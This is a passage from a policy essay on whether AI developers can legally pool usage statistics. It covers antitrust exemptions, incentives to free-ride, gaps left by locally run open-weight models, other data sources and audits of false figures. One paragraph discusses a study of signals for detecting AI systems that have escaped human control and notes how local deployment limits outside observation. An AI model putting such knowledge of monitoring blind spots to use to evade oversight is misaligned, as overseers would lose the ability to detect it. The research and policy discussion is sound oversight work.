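Most shared monitoring would not qualify. A monthly count of discharge letters by model, for example, relates to none of the six risks. A report on how many hospitals rely on one model is more likely to qualify, because a failure could disrupt critical infrastructure and harm public health. A log of serious outages could qualify for the same reason. A developer could probably also share the percentage of ordinary accounts that match an attack pattern, since other developers need that figure to use a warning safely.

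Even the report on hospitals could fail the purpose test. A shared monitor's figures would be meant for economists, hospital managers and labour officials as well as security staff. If these other uses made up more than an insubstantial part of the exchange, the exemption would no longer apply. The monitor could run a separate pool for security, with its own staff and rules, but it would then collect much of the same data twice, and the general statistics would still be unprotected.

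Excluding price and cost information creates a smaller problem. A table showing both revenue and task counts would let a reader calculate the average price per task, even though task counts alone aren't prices. Spending figures also help explain how AI use is changing, but a pool that wanted them would have to collect them under ordinary antitrust law.

The bill leaves the existing rules in place for anything outside its exemption, so it doesn't make sharing usage statistics illegal. Congress could cover these statistics by turning the old safety zone into law, with tests for the data's age and aggregation instead of a security purpose. This would suit the data better than stretching the definition of a security risk to include ordinary office work.

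### Slowing development is a different matter

Most of the public argument since September 2026 has been about whether developers may agree to slow down, which is a much harder legal question than whether they may pool statistics. A joint pause limits what companies produce, and Felstead notes that courts regard agreements to restrict output as typical of what the Sherman Act was meant to prevent. According to a Lawfare article, a coordinated pause may be the industry's most valuable safety measure, but it is also the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

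In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for an intentional slowdown and an antitrust exemption that would let rivals coordinate it. Ferguson responded within days that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He worried that regulation would protect the leading companies from new competitors. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. His position is consistent with his support for new guidelines, which would explain the law rather than remove part of it as an exemption would.

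On 17 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Two months later, the experts consulted by the Chamber were still debating whether Congress should create any exemption.

A few days after Gold's report, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, which could have harmed their paying customers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs would need to prove an actual agreement. Public statements by several chief executives that AI is moving too fast would not normally be enough, since companies can reach the same view separately.

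In October the Trump administration dismissed AI developers' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt by large companies to keep competitors out. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the request, which developers had raised with both Congress and regulators, as a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The criticism doesn't apply as easily to a pool of statistics on AI use. It would be fair if only the large developers could read the figures, but public figures would help a start-up find industries that the large developers serve badly.

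A monitor could still be drawn into a competition case over a slowdown in AI development. If developers secretly agreed to limit training, each could use monthly data on computing power to check that the others were complying, and a plaintiff could then present the monitor as the means of enforcing the agreement. This is a good reason to keep training runs, spare capacity and release dates out of a pool of data on AI use, even if members consider such data useful for safety. A government that wants to verify a lawful pause can collect the data itself without sharing one developer's data with the others.

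### Statute, guidance, state supervision or existing law

Tim Schnabel and a co-author argued in Just Security in August that the July bill would help stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. Schnabel heads the Law Reform Institute, which has endorsed the bill. The best argument for a new statute is that nothing else can reliably protect companies from private lawsuits. Even if an agency promises not to sue, customers can still sue for triple damages.

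Most of the experts who answered the Chamber's question opposed a statutory exemption, and the most common view was that guidance would be enough. The Chamber asked about slowing or coordinating releases, so their opposition may not extend to a narrow rule on statistics. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and published their answers without names or a full count, but their reasons are still worth taking seriously. One expert said industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that hurt competition. Another thought guidance was easier to correct when technology changes.

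The US antitrust agencies can also withdraw their guidance, as they did in 2023 and 2024. A deeper difficulty is that in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding kept buildings safe. Under that decision, a court may refuse to weigh greater safety against weaker competition, whatever the agencies' guidance says. This is a serious problem for companies that agree to delay a model. Companies that pool statistics have an easier defence, because they can argue that better information helps customers choose, which benefits competition itself.

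*Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*, published in Just Security in September 2026, proposes state supervision as another route. Federal antitrust law generally doesn't apply to private conduct if a state has clearly chosen to replace competition with regulation and actively supervises that conduct. In 2015 the Supreme Court denied this protection to a North Carolina dental board run mostly by practising dentists, because the state had not supervised the board's attempts to stop other businesses from whitening teeth.

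A state could review each agreement for a joint pause and reject it if the risk didn't justify the delay. Sharing statistics doesn't seem to need that much oversight. California could require developers to send their usage figures to a state office, which would publish totals. Each company would then be obeying a law on its own, and rivals would exchange no information unless the published figures revealed too much. Either approach would need new state law, and neither would protect a company in Europe.

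Others think existing law already leaves enough room. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues that developers can do more together than the debate over an exemption suggests, through several existing legal routes that differ in protection and oversight. For example, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that qualifying joint research is judged under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss. The Act lets participants collect and exchange research information, but it excludes exchanges of sales data that the joint project doesn't reasonably need, so a pool would have to explain why it needed each type of data it collected.

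Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. In 2014 it issued a favourable letter for a platform on which companies would share information about cyber threats. Felstead considers this route more onerous than general guidance, and a letter does not bind private plaintiffs or foreign authorities. The route still seems well suited to a statistical pool, because the department's answer would depend heavily on details that general guidance would have to leave open.

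Existing law looks sufficient for a cautious first version of a usage pool. A new statute would be more useful for joint action against attackers. The pool could publish quarterly totals at least three months old, drawn from at least five companies, and leave out any row that one company dominates. An independent compiler would see the companies' data, and customers would get the results at the same time as developers. If the members sent this design to the Justice Department before collecting any data, it would be much harder for a plaintiff to portray the pool as a secret arrangement.

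## Who joins, who stays out and what remains unseen

Even if lawyers approve a pool, companies still need a reason to join. Each would rather read the results while its competitors do the work, which economists call free-riding. Even if every large American developer joined, the pool would still miss the growing share of AI use that runs on other companies' models.

### Six firms and a reason to wait

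In a simple example, six firms could each contribute to a pool. Contributing costs a firm 3, counting engineers' time, legal advice and the risk of a leak. Each contribution is worth 1 to every firm with access, including the contributor. The table shows one firm's net gain.

| Other firms that contribute | It contributes | It abstains, and access is open | It abstains, and only contributors get access |
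|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

With open access, a firm always gets 2 more by abstaining than by contributing. If all six firms abstain for this reason, each gets 0, although each would get 3 if all contributed. Giving the data only to contributors makes contributing the better choice when the other five take part, since it yields 3 and abstaining yields 0.

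The rule doesn't get a pool started, though, because a firm benefits from joining only if at least three others join too. Four firms could solve this by signing agreements that take effect only once all four have signed. A pool can also collapse after it forms. *Challenges and Opportunities of Blockchain for Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing* (2022) warns that companies may share less when others give them little in return, because contributing is risky. For example, customers may take a reported attack as a sign that the company is vulnerable.

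The example assumes that all six firms have the same costs and benefits, that the benefits add up, that every contribution is honest, and that nobody passes the data on. The first assumption is the least realistic. A developer with half the market already has much of the information a pool could provide. If each competitor's contribution is worth only 0.3 to it, joining brings 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5, which is less than the cost of 3. The company whose records matter most may therefore have the least reason to join.

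A small vendor with no spare engineers might face a burden of 7 from joining, when the most it could gain is 6. Researchers and patient groups have no usage data to contribute, so a rule that only contributors can read the totals would exclude them, even though giving them access would be little burden on the members.

A pool can avoid most of this harm by publishing some of its results. If half the value is public and the other five firms contribute, a firm that abstains gets 2.5, still less than 3. Broad quarterly totals could be public, while contributors also get custom analyses of their own data. Warnings that a model gets doses wrong should go to everyone at once, since patients at a hospital outside the pool didn't choose to stay out.

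### What members of real exchanges do

The best evidence on why people contribute comes from security exchanges. *To share or not to share* (Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues, 2019) surveyed all 424 members of the Swiss national ISAC, where membership and sharing are voluntary. The members were senior managers responsible for their organisations' cybersecurity, and 262 (62 percent) responded. Respondents reported how often they shared their own knowledge and how often they responded to what others had shared.

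Members who expected help in return shared more and responded more to others. Those who found sharing slow or laborious did less of both, and the link was especially clear for responding. Members who hoped for a bonus, better pay or job security shared more often but didn't respond more, and the same was true of those who thought their colleagues' knowledge was useful. Members who expected sharing to improve their reputation did no more of either.

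The last result suggests another reason why the American banks contributed more once they could see who else was contributing. They may have cared less about prestige than about evidence that others were doing their part. But the survey's findings are correlations between self-reported answers, and people who rarely share have a reason to describe sharing as hard work. The survey also covered only existing members, so it can't explain why other companies stayed out.

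Participation in a sharing service can shrink within a few years, as it did in Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), run by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Companies and federal agencies use AIS to exchange technical signs of cyberattacks, called indicators. The number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, The Record reported, partly because CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. The number of indicators shared fell by 93 percent over the same period, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. CISA blamed part of that drop on a single federal partner that had stopped sharing.

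The number of indicators shared rose from about 1 million in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024. The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General found that one private company had supplied 89 percent of the public collection. HSToday's *OIG* adds that the same company supplied 83 percent of the federal collection, and that the number of users had fallen by 65 percent since 2020. All other participants together probably supplied between 1 and 2 million indicators, not much more than the 2023 total.

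If one such contributor left a usage pool, AI use would appear to collapse. A monitor should therefore calculate trends only from companies that reported in both periods, and publish its largest contributor's share of the total. The Swiss survey is another reason to start with request counts, which take developers little effort to prepare.

### What the developers' records leave out

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that companies chose the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The committees found that the models were widely used but that much of this use was hard to track (House Homeland Security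 Committee, 2026). A company can rename a downloaded model and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from.

The committees spent seven months examining three companies through document requests and briefings. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. Each day, one handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls, for a total of about 10 million tasks a month. Airbnb has paid no Chinese developer for the models, so these tasks wouldn't appear in any developer's usage logs or sales figures.

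DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, which is embedded in a larger system, could take six months, but that it could switch most other uses almost immediately. Financial regulators want this kind of information, and only the operator has it.

Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a model from China's Moonshot AI. This became public only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model. Until then, a customer who answered a survey honestly could have named the wrong company as the model's developer.

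The chairs want Chinese models kept out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, so they had reason to choose striking cases. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) quotes the report as calling the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive". The report is good evidence that large companies can run AI at scale without any developer knowing, but weak evidence of how many do.

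Broader figures exist, but they disagree widely.

| Measure | Open-weight share |
|---|---|
| Tokens on OpenRouter, week of 23 November 2026 | 78% |
| Tokens, Menlo Ventures' estimate for September 2026 | 19% |
| US companies' spending on models, Menlo Ventures' 2026 report | 4% |

OpenRouter's share was 31 percent a year earlier. Its customers can switch models easily and many of them run AI agents, so they probably care more about price than most companies do. The other two figures come from a report by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. The report drew on a survey of 400 decision-makers at US companies, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). The spending figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026).

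Menlo's two figures look contradictory but fit together. Open-weight models cost about $0.13 per million tokens on average, compared with $0.70 for closed ones. With 19 percent of tokens, their share of spending would be

(0.19 × 0.13) / (0.19 × 0.13 + 0.81 × 0.70) ≈ 4%

None of this measures how much companies use AI models on their own machines. Spending data may miss companies that download a model for free. Download counts are no better at measuring use, because one copy can serve millions of requests or none. Stanford HAI, a university institute that studies AI, calls measuring the adoption of open models "inherently hard".

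Companies that build their own models create another gap. If a bank trains a fraud detector from scratch, no outside developer has any record of it. In Menlo's report, the share of AI developers that adapted existing models through further training rose from 6 to 10 percent in a year. Of those, 91 percent relied on outside partners, and a monitor could ask these partners for figures.

An American pool would also lack foreign developers' records. In the week ending 22 November, Chinese models accounted for 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

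### When growth looks like decline

These gaps make the total too low and can also reverse the reported trend. Suppose a region's hospitals complete 90 million AI tasks a month, all on models hosted by members of the pool, and then move a third of that work to open-weight models on their own machines. The pool would now report 60 million tasks, although the hospitals use AI as much as before.

If their use also grew by 20 percent, they would complete 108 million tasks, of which the pool would count 72 million. The pool's figure would therefore fall by 20 percent in a year when actual use rose by the same percentage. Total use would have to grow by 50 percent for the pool's figure to stay level.

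Individual companies have already made similar changes. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made Chinese open-weight models the default for its engineers and moved routine work away from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. 凤凰网科技 reports that Coinbase's AI spending fell by almost half while its token use kept growing. Lindy, a start-up with 25 employees, switched its default from Claude to DeepSeek in June and says its costs for running models fell by about 95 percent. Anyone with only the American developers' records would see both moves as falling demand.

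A monitor can correct for the shift if it has an estimate of how much work is local. If a survey puts the share at 25 to 40 percent, the 60 million counted tasks imply a true total somewhere in the wide range of 80 to 100 million.

### Other places to look

| Source | What it adds | What it misses | Privacy or surveillance cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | Rented computing, including machines that run open-weight models | The purpose of the work; companies' own servers | Low for billing records, very high for inspecting machines |
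| Model routers | Traffic to competing developers | Companies that connect directly or run models locally | One company handles prompts for many models |
| Surveys of operators | Local, in-house and foreign models | Models hidden inside bought products | Low, if a statistical office keeps the answers confidential |
| Insurers | Losses, alongside a description of how the customer uses AI | Uninsured losses and most near misses | High, because claims files can name patients and employees |
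| Procurement records | Planned government use, even offline | Most private purchases, and whether anyone uses the product | Low for individuals, but attackers could learn which model to target |

A cloud provider knows which customer rented a machine, for how long and with what kind of chip, but not whether the customer used it to write discharge letters or render a film, unless the provider breaks its promise of privacy and inspects what the customer is running. Providers can give better usage figures when they run an open-weight model themselves and charge by the token.

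In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) considered many of the same sources for a different purpose, detecting AI systems that have escaped human control. They interviewed 14 experts and concluded that outsiders can observe less and less as AI moves from the cloud to local machines. They also noted that the cloud and API companies with the best view are not the ones now watching for safety risks. They knew of no confirmed case to test their methods on, so the methods are untested.

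They rate network traffic to companies that run models as a valuable warning sign. Collecting it for statistics seems too intrusive for what it would reveal. Internet providers would have to log which organisations, and possibly which employees, contact which AI services, and the logs would still miss a model running on a hospital's own server.

Operators may be the best source of usage data. Coinbase sends its engineers' requests through an internal gateway, a program that passes each one to a suitable model. A gateway can count hosted and local use in the same unit, and the company can report monthly totals per model without releasing prompts. Employers could also use the gateway to read their staff's prompts, so they should collect the totals separately from the prompts. A small clinic is unlikely to have a gateway and would need a simple survey instead.

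An insurer could link AI use to harm. If it covered 500 hospitals for AI errors and asked each how many letters its AI writes, it would have both the claims and a rough measure of use. But claims can take years to arrive, and hospitals have a reason to understate their use if heavier use raises their premiums.

Procurement records can reveal AI use by organisations that would never join shared monitoring, although a tender shows only what the buyer planned to purchase. IANS describes a Chinese military tender from July for a cyber training facility that had to include DeepSeek. Another military project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet.

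The House chairs propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. This would help hospitals answer surveys correctly and trace a fault to a model. Sellers would object that the list exposes trade secrets, and some might leave models out.

No combination of these sources would count every local task. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* observes that downloaded models have "no port of entry to block", which also means there is no entry point at which to count them. A complete count would require software on private computers that reports to the monitor. Some hospitals run models locally so that patients' notes never leave the building, and a better statistic does not justify taking that protection away. The monitor should estimate local use from surveys and publish the margin of error.

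### Catching false figures

If a pool gives data only to contributors, a firm can gain access by submitting invented figures. In the six-firm example, a firm that makes up its figures at a cost of 0.5 while the others report honestly gets 5 from their contributions. It ends up with 4.5, compared with 3 if it had been honest. If auditors deny access to any firm they catch, they have to catch more than 30 percent of cheats to make honesty the better choice. A later ban that takes another 3 from the firm lowers this threshold to about 19 percent.

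Companies can also mislead without inventing anything. A developer could leave out the week of an outage or report error rates only for its best product. *Rethinking Information Sharing for Actionable Threat Intelligence* (2017) describes members of security exchanges who send indicators too old to be useful. *Beyond Free Riding* (2017) criticises earlier work for judging contributions by volume, a measure that wouldn't identify such members as free riders.

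Checking can be neglected even when the figures are only about the exchange itself. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) had to recommend that CISA set up a formal process to verify how many indicators AIS had shared. For AI usage data, an outside auditor could combine several tests:

- **Compare records from different companies.** If vendors report 1.5 million letters at four calls each, the developer should have about 6 million calls. Invoices provide another check, since customers rarely pay for requests they didn't make.
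- **Check a random sample.** If a company has put 5 percent of its tasks in the wrong category, a sample of 60 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them.
- **Send test requests.** A sample from a log can't reveal what the company left out of it. The auditor could send 200 requests through ordinary accounts and check that the log contains them all. If the company randomly omits 2 percent of requests, there is a 98 percent chance that at least one of the 200 is missing.
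- **Fix the log in advance.** The company could give the auditor a hash of each day's log. If it later changed the log, the hash would no longer match. This doesn't help if the log was false from the start.

Each test has a drawback. Auditors who check categories may have to read customers' prompts, so they should work on the company's premises and take away only their results. A company that recognises the test accounts could treat them differently from other accounts.

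Secure aggregation makes auditing harder, but spot checks are still possible. In the earlier three-firm example, an auditor could check firm A's true figure against its log and ask B and C to confirm the masks that A added to it. The auditor would learn A's figure but not B's or C's, because the mask that B and C share would remain secret.

The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked information sharing second in importance and protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh. A usage pool would need both from the start, but it wouldn't need to audit every member equally. If a small vendor supplies 1 percent of the total, even a wholly invented figure would change the total by only about 1 percent, so comparing the vendor's records with other companies' may be enough. Auditors should spend most of their time on the largest contributors and on any company whose figures change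 sharply just after it learns what the others reported.
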